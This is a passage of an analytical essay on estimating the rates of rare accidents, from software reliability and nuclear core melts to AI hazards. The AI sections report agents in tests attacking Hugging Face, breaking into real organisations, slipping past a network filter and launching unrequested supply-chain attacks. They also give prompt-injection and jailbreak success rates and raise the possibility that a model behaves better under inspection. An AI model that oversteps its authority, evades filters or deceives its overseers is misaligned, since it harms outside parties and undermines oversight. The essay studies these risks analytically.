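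An observer can start with more confidence, but then most of the final confidence comes from the starting belief. In the simplest version of the model, someone who needs a median life of a million hours and can test for only 1,000 hours must believe before testing that the median is 999,000 hours.

Littlewood and Strigini looked for good reasons for such a belief and found each one too weak. One is the developer's past success. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable program ten times out of ten, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the chance that the next program falls short is still 1/12, or about 8 per cent. Another is debugging, but this removes the faults that cause frequent errors first and leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault. A third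 is having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the output that most versions agree on. But an input that is difficult for one team tends to be difficult for the others, so the versions fail together more often than they would by chance.

The two did not claim that very reliable software is impossible. American telephone switches had reportedly kept downtime to three minutes a year or less, but engineers learned this from years of operation and could not have known it beforehand. One remedy is to design the rest of the plant so that nobody has to rely on a claim of such high reliability. British nuclear guidelines told assessors never to assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and called for separate protection where more reliability was needed. Testers can check that figure because, by the rule of three, they need only 30,000 demands without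 a failure.

### The disputed rate of nuclear accidents

Nuclear power has had a few serious accidents, enough to calculate a rate but too few to settle how that rate has changed. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, counted ten core melts in about 14,500 reactor-years. A core melt is an accident in which a reactor's fuel overheats and at least partly melts, whether or not radiation escapes, and a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.

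Other counts differ. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque treated the three melted reactors at Fukushima as one event. *The economic assessment of the risks of nuclear power accidents* (Bizet and Lévêque, 2016) cites a count of 12, and a book chapter, *General Conclusions*, gives 11 in 14,400 reactor-years. The next table shows how much the answer changes when only the definition changes.

| Events counted, up to 2011 | Number | Reactor-years per event | Years between events, for 433 reactors |
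|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl and Fukushima only | 2 | 7,250 | 17 |
| Core melts, Fukushima as one event | 10 | 1,450 | 3.3 |
| Core melts, each Fukushima reactor separate | 12 | 1,210 | 2.8 |
| An earlier, broader list by Benjamin Sovacool | 67 | 220 | 0.5 |

A narrow definition of a nuclear accident covers the harm that people fear most but leaves almost no data. With two events, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the accident rate runs from one per 60,000 reactor-years to one per 2,000. A broad definition gives a more precise rate, but for a mixture of events, most of which were nothing like Chernobyl. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also considered Sovacool's list unrepresentative, with too many American incidents.

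Reactor type matters too. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, in *How Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?*, list six core melts from 1969 onwards, counting Fukushima as one. Only three involved pressurised or boiling water reactors, and the others were at Chernobyl, which had a Soviet design, and at gas-cooled French reactors. Someone assessing a new pressurised water reactor could reasonably give the Chernobyl and French accidents less weight.

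A small count of accidents can easily mislead. After Fukushima, a French engineer and an economist argued in a newspaper that an accident in Europe was certain. They divided four melted reactors by 14,000 reactor-years, multiplied by Europe's 143 reactors and by 30 years, and got 1.2. They mistook this expected number of accidents for a probability. At that rate, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − e^(−1.2), or about 70 per cent. Counting the Fukushima meltdowns as one event lowers it to 46 per cent. Both percentages assume that reactors are no safer now than they were decades ago.

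Whether that assumption holds matters more than the exact count. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque tried several models on the same ten accidents. One kept the rate constant. Two others also kept it constant but combined the record with a prior, meaning an estimate held before looking at the data. If the prior is equivalent to a accidents in b reactor-years, and the record has y accidents in E reactor-years, the combined rate is

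(a + y) / (b + E)

In a fourth model, the rate fell by a fixed percentage each year. The table compares these models with a 2008 American industry estimate, which engineers calculated from the failure rates of parts.

| Method | Core melts per reactor-year | Reactor-years per melt | Years between melts, for 433 reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 0.00067 | 1,500 | 3.5 |
| Constant, with a prior of 1 in 3,500 | 0.00060 | 1,700 | 3.9 |
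| Constant, with a prior of 1 in 10,000 | 0.00043 | 2,300 | 5.4 |
| Falling rate, as of 2011 | 0.000032 | 31,000 | 72 |
| Industry estimate | 0.00002 | 50,000 | 115 |

The two priors change the answer little because each is worth less experience than the actual record. A firmer prior would outweigh the record. If we start from the industry's figure as 1 accident in 50,000 reactor-years, the ten accidents raise the estimate to one per 5,900. If we hold the same rate ten times as firmly, as 10 in 500,000, they raise it only to one per 26,000. Two people who agree on every accident can therefore reach estimates that differ fourfold because one trusts the engineers' calculation more.

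The constant rate fits the record badly. Roughly 430 reactors ran for the 22 years from 1990 to 2011, a total of about 9,500 reactor-years. The constant rate implies about six core melts, but there was only one, at Fukushima. If the rate were constant, there would be one or fewer only about 1 per cent of the time. The falling rate implies 1.3 melts. This comparison slightly favours the falling rate, because Escobar Rangel and Lévêque fitted it to the same accidents, but the decline is still hard to dismiss.

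It is much less certain how low the rate has fallen. In the falling-rate model, the rate halves every six years indefinitely. Extended to 2026, the model gives one core melt per 175,000 reactor-years, which is twelve times the total reactor-years of operation used to fit it. The single accident between 1990 and 2011 is consistent with any constant rate from one per 1,700 to one per 370,000 reactor-years.

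Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also doubted that one year's risk is independent of the next year's, because most of the same reactors keep running. They preferred a model that gives recent years more weight. In that model, Fukushima raised the expected rate of core melts tenfold, compared with 8 per cent in the constant-rate model. Such a large jump after one accident also means that the model's estimate was reassuringly low just before it.

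Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, used a much broader database of 174 accidents from 1946 to 2014, each of which killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. For accidents costing over $20 million, they found that the rate per reactor fell from the 1970s, dropped sharply after Chernobyl in 1986, and then settled at about 0.002 to 0.003 a year, or about one such accident a year worldwide. The decline is statistically significant if the record starts in the 1970s, but not if it starts after Chernobyl.

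On this evidence, costly nuclear accidents were partly an early-stage hazard, since their rate fell at first and then levelled off. This is compatible with a continuing decline in core melts, because engineers could have kept making melts rarer while pumps and pipes kept failing at a steady rate.

Some nuclear experts object to any estimate of this kind, arguing that each accident changed the reactors that came after it, so past accidents happened to machines that no longer exist. After Three Mile Island, for example, plants got full-scale control-room simulators and new emergency instructions. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers find stable patterns in the losses of companies that also learn. This reply is reasonable for common accidents but weaker for core melts, where a few improvements could remove most of the past causes.

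Bizet and Lévêque accept that past accident frequencies are not true probabilities, because reactors, sites and regulators differ. But they don't trust engineers' figures alone, because engineers calculate them by assuming that every plant follows the rules and that nobody has overlooked a way it could fail. The engineers' figure for a large release of radiation from a new European design is one per ten million reactor-years, while the historical frequency is about one per ten thousand.

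### Why the average loss misleads

Even a well-measured accident rate doesn't show how bad the accidents are. In Wheatley and colleagues' database, Fukushima accounts for nearly 60 per cent of the damage. Excluding it would cut the average loss per accident by more than half.

They describe losses since 1980 with a Pareto distribution. The chance that an accident costs more than x is

P(loss > x) = (u/x)^α

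where u is the smallest loss counted, here $20 million, and α is about 0.55. The smaller α is, the heavier the tail, meaning the more common the extreme losses. With this α, accidents ten times as costly are only 3.5 times rarer, so each tenfold step up in size adds more to total damage than the one before. Whenever α is 1 or less, the sum has no limit and the mean is infinite.

Real losses have some maximum, but nobody knows what it is, and the estimated average depends heavily on the maximum assumed. Wheatley and colleagues estimate an average loss of $1.5 billion a year if Fukushima is the worst possible accident, and $5.5 billion if the worst is ten times as large. Their formula with α at 0.55 gives about $4 billion for the second case, which is still more than twice the estimate for the first.

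When rare disasters account for most of the expected loss, the average in a historical record will usually be too low, even if the expected loss is finite. Suppose an industry loses $10 million in an ordinary year and has one chance in 1,000 each year of losing $100 billion. Its expected loss is about $110 million a year. But 95 per cent of 50-year records contain no disaster, and their average is $10 million, an eleventh of the true figure. The other 5 per cent give an average of at least $2 billion, which is far too high. Averaging many such records would cancel out these errors, but the analyst has only one record.

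The average loss would keep rising as more accidents were recorded. Under the Pareto formula, the largest of n losses is typically about u × n^(1/α), so with ten times as many accidents, the largest loss would typically be about 66 times as big.

The estimate of α is uncertain. According to *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015), Fukushima's 60 per cent share corresponds to an α of 0.4. The paper also argues that the largest accidents are "dragon kings", outliers that arise when a failure runs out of control. For radiation releases, Wheatley and colleagues found statistically significant evidence of such outliers, but from only 15 accidents, four of them outliers.

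They forecast a 50 per cent chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, but called this forecast extremely uncertain. A later analysis of more than 200 accidents, summarised in ISHN's *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say*, also found that accidents on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima were more likely than not to happen once or twice a century.

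The median loss fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, even as the tail of the loss distribution became heavier. Part of the fall may have occurred because more small accidents were reported after Three Mile Island. A manager who saw accidents becoming rarer and usually cheaper would have thought the danger was shrinking, even though most of the expected loss lay in an accident that had not yet happened.

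### Disasters that leave no observers

If a disaster would kill everyone who might record it, historians will never find one in the record, however great the danger was. Suppose the chance of such a disaster is either 1 per cent or 50 per cent a century. An outside observer would expect to see ten centuries without one 90 per cent of the time in the first case and 0.1 per cent of the time in the second, so a record with no disasters would be strong evidence for the lower risk. People inside the world can only ever see such a record, so on this argument they can learn nothing about the risk from it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this gap in the evidence the anthropic shadow in 2010.

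Philosophers disagree about whether surviving a danger is evidence that the danger was small. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen. The prisoner could not have observed any other result, yet would be right to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. By the same reasoning, survival is some evidence that a danger was small. The answer depends on whether people should treat their own existence as something that might not have happened or as a fixed starting point.

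The practical response to survivorship bias is to look for evidence that does not depend on people having avoided the disaster. Astronomers can count craters on the Moon, because an impact there would not have wiped out humanity. People also survive smaller versions of a disaster and can report them. The bias is weaker for disasters that some people would survive. Two rival states have had nuclear weapons since 1949 without a nuclear war. Even if the 77 years were independent trials and enough people would have survived a war to record it, the rule of three would rule out only risks above about 4 per cent a year.

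### Event trees and shared causes

When there are too few accidents to count, engineers can break an accident into steps and measure each step separately. A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. Suppose an emergency generator fails if it has no fuel (a 2 per cent chance), if its starter fails (2 per cent) or if someone has left it switched off (1 per cent). Any one of these is enough, so the generator has about a 5 per cent chance of failing.

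An event tree works forwards from a first event through each safeguard. A hypothetical reactor loses outside power 0.03 times a year, or about once in 33 years. It has two emergency generators, each with a 5 per cent chance of failing. If both fail, there is a 10 per cent chance that workers won't restore power before the core is damaged.

| What happens after outside power is lost | Calculation | Times per reactor-year |
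|---|---|---|
| At least one generator runs | 0.03 × 0.9975 | 0.0299 |
| Both fail, but power returns in time | 0.03 × 0.0025 × 0.9 | 0.0000675 |
| Both fail, and power does not return in time | 0.03 × 0.0025 × 0.1 | 0.0000075 |

The estimate is one damaged core per 133,000 reactor-years, and none of the inputs required data from core-damage accidents. The weak step is multiplying 5 per cent by 5 per cent to get 0.0025, which is correct only if the generators fail independently.

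Now suppose that a tenth of each generator's failures come from a cause that stops both, such as a bad batch of fuel. The chance that both fail is then

0.1 × 0.05 + (0.9 × 0.05)² = 0.0070

The rate of core damage is nearly three times the first estimate. A third generator would cut the danger by a factor of 20 if the generators failed independently, but by only about a quarter if the shared cause stops all three.

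A shared cause can also connect different branches. Suppose a flood strikes once in 1,000 years, cuts the power lines, submerges the generators and blocks the roads that repair crews need, and leads to core damage half the time. That adds 0.0005 a year to the estimated frequency of core damage, 67 times the original estimate for the whole tree. Similarly, at Fukushima an earthquake cut off outside power and the tsunami then flooded most of the emergency generators. Specialists in the method told Wheatley and colleagues that it is sound but that engineers often apply it only to normal operation or to failures that begin inside the plant. So an event tree's figure may be very low only because the analyst left out the worst branch.

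### Precursors and near misses

A precursor is a near miss or partial failure that would have become an accident if more had gone wrong. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has analysed precursors systematically since 1979. Its staff read the reports that plants must file, enter the reported failures into a model of the plant, and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. If a fault went unnoticed for months, they calculate how much it raised the risk over that time. The commission counts an event as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

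In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin liner. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission put the added chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000. An incident at the same plant in 1977 was a more important warning. A valve stuck open and operators cut back the emergency cooling water, as operators at Three Mile Island did 18 months later. The Davis-Besse reactor was at low power, and the staff found the open valve in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to alert other plants, but it had not done so when the Three Mile Island accident began.

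Adding up these chances gives a rough accident rate. Suppose that in 1,000 reactor-years without a core melt, analysts find 20 precursors with a chance of 1 in 10,000 each and one with a chance of 5 in 1,000. The sum is 0.007 expected core melts, or 7 per million reactor-years. The rule of three, which uses only the absence of melts, would allow a rate as high as 3,000 per million. The precursor estimate is much more precise, but that precision comes from the model of the remaining safeguards, which can contain the same false assumption of independence as any event tree.

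Counting near misses does not by itself get around this. Suppose that in a million flights, 300 come within one safeguard of an accident and none becomes one. By the rule of three, that last safeguard fails at most 3 times in 300, or 1 per cent of the time. The accident rate is then at most 1 per cent of 300 per million, or 3 per million, which is the same limit that a million accident-free flights gives without the near-miss data. The near misses help only if someone tests the last safeguard separately. If it never fails in 10,000 realistic simulations, the limit drops to about 0.09 per million.

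Near misses are still useful for finding causes missing from the model. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and air traffic controllers, who get some protection from penalties when they report their own mistakes. The number of reports is a poor measure of danger, because it rises when people trust the system and falls when they fear blame. A fall in minor incidents can also mislead when large accidents have different causes. For example, better pumps may prevent hundreds of small leaks at a nuclear plant without reducing the risk of a flood over its sea wall.

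## Applying the tests to artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) has no single accident rate, because its failures have little in common. A robotaxi can hit a cyclist, a chatbot can invent a court case, and a program working on a task can break into another company's computers. The evidence is also uneven. One robotaxi company publishes both its crashes and its mileage, while knowledge of the other hazards comes mostly from laboratory tests and a few disclosed incidents.

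### Automated driving

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.67 crashes per million miles in which anyone was injured, whoever was at fault. It estimates that human drivers would have had 3.77 in the same places, so its cars had 82 per cent fewer. Its cars were in three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. The count of three may be too low, because Waymo excludes a crash if it can't obtain the police report.

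The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo raises the human rate because drivers fail to report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous.

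The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's independent comparison, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Researchers read the crash reports and kept only the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 per cent. With only 64 crashes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that reduction runs from about 60 to 76 per cent. For injury crashes alone, the reduction was 81 per cent, close to Waymo's own figure.

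In the IIHS results, Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent below the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent below it in San Francisco, and 4 per cent above it in Austin, where there were few crashes to count. An average across cities may therefore be a poor forecast for a new city.

Critics object that the average human driver is too easy a standard. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the argument that comparing new cars full of sensors with a fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers mostly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Insurance claims partly address this objection. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which Waymo took part, found 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for all human-driven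 cars and 90 per cent fewer than for the newest ones.

A comparison with professional drivers would be a harder test, but nobody has made a sound one. *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026) describes a report that put Waymo's rate of serious crashes at 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire cars. Its researchers later retracted the comparison because of discrepancies in the city's data. The comparison was weak anyway because it relied on three Waymo crashes and, as City Journal points out, the confidence intervals for the two fleets overlapped.

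A robotaxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to injure, which lowers the injury rate without any improvement in driving. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52 per cent of driverless vehicles in reported crashes were unoccupied. In a sample of 167 crashes, someone was injured in 44 per cent of those with a passenger aboard and 14 per cent of those without, or 28 per cent overall. If every Waymo car had carried a passenger, and injuries had risen by the ratio of 44 to 28, Waymo's injury rate would be about 1.04 per million miles, 72 per cent below the benchmark. This correction is rough because the sample includes other companies' cars and trips with passengers may use different roads.

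None of these corrections comes close to removing Waymo's advantage on injuries, but the record is too short to show whether its cars are better or worse than human drivers at avoiding deaths. City Journal counts two fatal crashes in Waymo's first 220 million driverless miles. At the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about 2.4 deaths over that distance. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* also notes that Waymo has too few miles to report fatal crashes separately.

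Waymo's injury crash rate seems to be falling, but this may only be because its cars are driving on safer streets. Its figures to the end of March 2026 imply about 156 injury crashes in 220.6 million miles, and the June figures imply about 183. Unless Waymo revised the earlier data, its cars had about 27 injury crashes in the 50.7 million miles added between the two reports, or 0.53 per million, compared with 0.71 before. Chance alone would produce a drop that large about one time in ten. The human benchmark was also lower for the added miles, at about 3.2 per million instead of 3.9, so the cars probably did more of their driving on safer streets. Waymo's rate was 83 per cent below the benchmark for the added miles and 82 per cent below it before.

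Waymo's cars have kept roughly the same safety advantage over human drivers for years. Jang cites a study by Waymo's researchers that found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, and the company has since driven 38 times as far. Waymo tested its cars for years with a person at the wheel before the public record of driverless miles starts, so the steepest part of any early fall in the crash rate probably came during that testing.

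The remaining crashes are of a particular kind. The next table gives Waymo's injury crashes to June 2026.

| Type of crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | −86% |
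| With motorcycles | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions. In Jang's data on all companies, an automated car ran into the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times that another vehicle ran into it. If that ratio held for Waymo's 88 rear-end crashes, its cars would have hit the vehicle ahead in about ten. Most of the others would persist for as long as people drive behind robotaxis, however good the software becomes. Abrupt braking could still be part of the cause. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, which covers events up to 2023, described cars that braked hard for no obvious reason and claimed that self-driving cars had about twice the human rate of rear-end collisions. Waymo's current rate of rear-end collisions that injure someone is about half the human rate.

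The mechanism favours further improvement because crashes are easy to notice, the cars record what happened, and nobody gains by defeating each fix. But the same software runs in every car, so one mistake can affect a whole fleet, and a car can meet a situation its software has not learned to handle. IEEE Spectrum describes a Cruise robotaxi that ran into the back of an articulated bus in 2023 because its software predicted the bus's position as if it were an ordinary bus. In May 2026 Waymo paused freeway service to improve how its cars handled construction sites. The company was acting on a precursor, as no crash had been reported at such a site in Phoenix, according to *Data*, a news article about Waymo's record there. Waymo has so far operated in cities with little snow, and it is now testing its system in a new model of car.

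On this evidence, crashes caused by the driving software are an early-stage hazard that is already low on the streets where Waymo operates. It seems about 95 per cent likely that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than the average driver there. The claim is much less certain for deaths, for driving on freeways or in snow, and for other companies, which report their crashes but do not have to publish their mileage.

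### False statements by language models

A language model is a program trained to predict text, and it can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one. Researchers call such errors hallucinations and usually measure them by asking the model a fixed set of questions with known answers. The result depends on how they treat questions the model declines to answer.

OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two of its models on the same test of short factual questions:

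| Result | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 76% | 54% |

The newer model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, made about a third as many false statements per question as the older model, mainly because it declined to answer more than half of the questions. Its error rate per answer given fell by less than a third. It also gave slightly fewer right answers, so it would look slightly worse on that measure alone. Errors per question is the more useful measure for a user who takes every answer as fact, but a user deciding whether to trust an answer needs the error rate per answer.

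Newer models have not always made fewer errors. On OpenAI's test of questions about people, o1 gave false answers 16 per cent of the time, its successor o3 33 per cent, and the smaller o4-mini 48 per cent. OpenAI attributed o3's result to the model making more claims overall, both right and wrong. These models date from 2024 or 2025, and the questions were chosen to be hard, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often people now get false answers in ordinary use.

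Whether developers can eliminate false statements depends on what a model is allowed to do when it does not know the answer. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that no language model can correctly solve every problem that a computer could in principle solve. A model used as a general problem solver must therefore sometimes be wrong. The proof does not establish how often errors would occur or whether they would matter.

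*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that some errors follow from the way developers first train a model. Many facts, such as a stranger's birthday, can't be worked out from other facts. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthday questions wrong after this first stage. But later training can teach it to say that it doesn't know. A program that took its answers from a fixed list and declined all other questions would never hallucinate, though it would be of little use.

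They blame the scoring of tests for much of what remains. If a wrong answer and a refusal both score zero, guessing always pays. They propose giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong one, where t is a stated level of confidence. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering gains points on average only when the model's confidence, p, is greater than the threshold, t. If t is 75 per cent, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and a model with 60 per cent confidence loses 0.6 points on average by answering.

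Both arguments can be right. Developers can remove most guessing, which is a defect, but they can't make a model that answers every question correctly, and users want answers to hard questions. The model would also have to detect when an answer was uncertain, and its confidence estimates can be wrong. The error rate will therefore most likely fall and then level off above zero (confidence perhaps 85 per cent).

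The trend in actual harm is much less certain. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a database of court cases in which someone submitted material invented by AI, and it had more than 500 entries by the end of 2025. Like the British count of Saxonite accidents in 1904, the database lacks a denominator. Nobody knows how many court documents people wrote with AI over the same period, so a growing list could reflect more use, closer checking by judges or worse models.

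### Malicious instructions in what a model reads

A language model that reads email or web pages for its user may find instructions there that someone else planted. If it follows them, it might send private files to a stranger. Security specialists call this kind of attack prompt injection.

The cause of prompt injection is closely tied to what makes language models useful. Programmers largely solved SQL injection, an older attack on databases, by keeping commands separate from data. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models have no such boundary, because they process everything they read as one stream of text. The agency warned that a complete fix may never exist, and advised organisations to limit the damage a deceived model could do. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that the problem was unlikely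 ever to be fully solved, and compared it to scams on the web. This admission is somewhat more credible because OpenAI sells a product that depends on resisting these attacks.

Measured success rates for planted instructions have fallen. In August 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that they succeeded in 23.6 per cent of tests of its browser assistant without safeguards and in 11.2 per cent with safeguards. In November it reported a rate of about 1 per cent for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, with further safeguards. The tests differed, so these figures do not form a proper trend, and Anthropic said that 1 per cent was still a meaningful risk.

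An attacker can also try again. In a broader test of Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported the chance that at least one attack succeeded:

| Attempts allowed | Measured | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The gap at 100 attempts suggests that some targets resist almost every attack while others fail quickly. The weak targets matter most when an attacker can choose among many, so the success rate for a single attempt is a poor guide to the danger.

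A low success rate for a fixed list of attacks can also mislead, because developers may have trained the model on similar attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt. Attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks.

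The best evidence that attacks now take more effort comes from a related problem, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that its experts needed about 10 minutes to get around one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. They still succeeded with every system they tested. Seven hours of work might deter a casual attacker but not a determined one, and once someone has found a working attack, others may be able to reuse it with little effort.

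Prompt injection looks persistent, as card fraud has been, because its source is hard to separate from the technology's benefit and attackers adapt. About 90 per cent confidence in this seems justified for models of the present design, though a design that kept instructions apart from data could change that. How much harm prompt injection does depends heavily on what people let these systems do. For example, an assistant that can read email but not send it can't forward a private file by email, whatever it is told. The natural accident rate would be the number of attacks per million documents read, but nobody publishes that figure.

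### Agents that act outside their authorised scope

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. It can exceed its authority even when no attacker is involved. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI said that on 20 September an agent in training got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot.

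Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

These cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because the disclosures don't include the number of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong. The 700 agents also can't be treated as 700 separate failures, because they were communicating, and their decisions were no more independent than the meltdowns of neighbouring reactors at Fukushima. The attack on Hugging Face is better counted as one event when testing for a trend.

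In simulations, the total number of runs is known, so researchers can calculate how often a failure occurs. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, tested with the filters that block hacking requests switched off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on the software supply chain of targets outside its task. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent. If each model had 48 runs, the smallest equal number that fits both percentages, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 100 times.

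A completed attack requires both an attempt and the skill to succeed:

share of runs with a completed attack = share with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

If both models tried in 40 per cent of runs, Astra succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts and Sol in 16 per cent, and the whole increase came from skill. The models could also be equally skilled, with Astra trying more often. The remedy depends on the cause, because better training might reduce the attempts, but developers want models to have the skill. In either case Astra, the newer model, was more dangerous under these conditions, succeeding 4.6 times as often as Sol. The rate might be much lower in the public product, which has the filters on.

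Anthropic published more encouraging evidence in August 2026, in a study where automated AI researchers mitigated all ten model failures they were assigned. If AI can do this work, fixes might keep pace with new models. But ten successes out of ten are consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with failing on up to 26 per cent of such problems. Mitigating a failure also falls short of eliminating it. And because someone had to identify each failure before it could be assigned, the study provides little evidence about misbehaviour that nobody has noticed.

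Part of this hazard looks early-stage. Misconfigured tests and leaky isolation are ordinary engineering faults, and companies have strong reasons to fix them after such publicity. The rest is harder to classify, because the persistence that leads an agent to work around obstacles also makes it useful for long tasks. The available evidence does not show the rate falling. Any prediction about whether it will fall deserves not much better than even odds.

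### What carries over to the next model

A new AI model, like a new aircraft model, can restart the record of failures. False answers rose from o1 to o3, and unrequested attacks rose from Sol to Astra. Some of the record still carries over, because developers reuse safeguards, tests and knowledge of past failures. Running the same tests on successive models under the same conditions, and publishing each model's results separately, would show how much carries over.

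Even good test results may not predict what happens in use. A test can understate the danger if real attackers adapt, as with prompt injection, or overstate it if the test leaves out safeguards, as the Astra simulation deliberately did. Insurance claims provide a check on Waymo's driving record, but agents and chatbots have no comparable second source. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during tests, so measures of exposure should include testing.

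Developers could easily supply a denominator for agents' unauthorised actions by counting the hours that agents run with permission to act outside a sealed environment. They could then calculate a rate for each model and level of permission. The experience with automated cars suggests that they will not do this unprompted. American companies must report their robotaxi crashes but not their mileage, and IIHS's president, David Harkey, said that the federal data are not good enough for monitoring a large expansion. The rate would also depend on how broadly "unauthorised action" was defined. Federal rules once required robotaxi companies to log scrapes that no human driver would report.

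### The case for ordinary safety learning

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. They expect it to transform society over decades, at a pace set by people and institutions. They distinguish the invention of a method from the development of products that use it and from the spread of those products. In slides of the same title based on the essay, Narayanan gives language models as an example of a method, an AI code editor as a product, and individuals who create simple apps with AI as early adopters. He also describes a big gap between models and products.

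Each stage takes time, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the delays to be longest where mistakes are dangerous. Hospitals and power companies face regulation and liability, and their staff must learn new routines, so adoption there lags decades behind what the technology can do. Slow adoption limits how many people an early failure can hurt and gives engineers time to fix it before use grows. On this view, AI hazards would mostly follow the course of boilers and jet aircraft.

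Automated cars are an example of such a lag. Google began its project in 2009, and the public could first ride without a driver in 2020. In the second quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars in its five main areas drove roughly one mile for every 16,000 driven in the United States. Over this period, companies had crashes, changed their software and in some cases stopped operating.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* considers the risks of accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend). It recommends resilience, so that society can absorb many kinds of failure, and treats the usual idea of superintelligent AI as incoherent. Jotwell's review, written for legal scholars, concludes from it that new laws against catastrophic AI would be premature and would aim at the wrong targets. Similarly, someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution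 could have prepared for some of its effects but could hardly have drafted the right factory laws.

### The case that learning will come too late

The first objection is that AI can spread faster than institutions learn. A car needs a street and often a permit, whereas anyone with an internet connection can use a new language model on the day of its release. In a 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, the writer Scott Alexander said that people in serious occupations were already using these models without waiting for their institutions to approve them. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay that makes many of the same points, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's view is popular mainly because people want it to be true, though even if true, this is not evidence against the view.

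A second objection is that AI can give misleading feedback. Prospect contrasts Narayanan and Kapoor with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has described AI systems that seem to deceive their users knowingly. If a model, unlike a boiler, behaved better during inspections, a falling rate of detected failures could mean that it had become better at avoiding detection, and no statistical test of the record could distinguish this from a real fall in failures.

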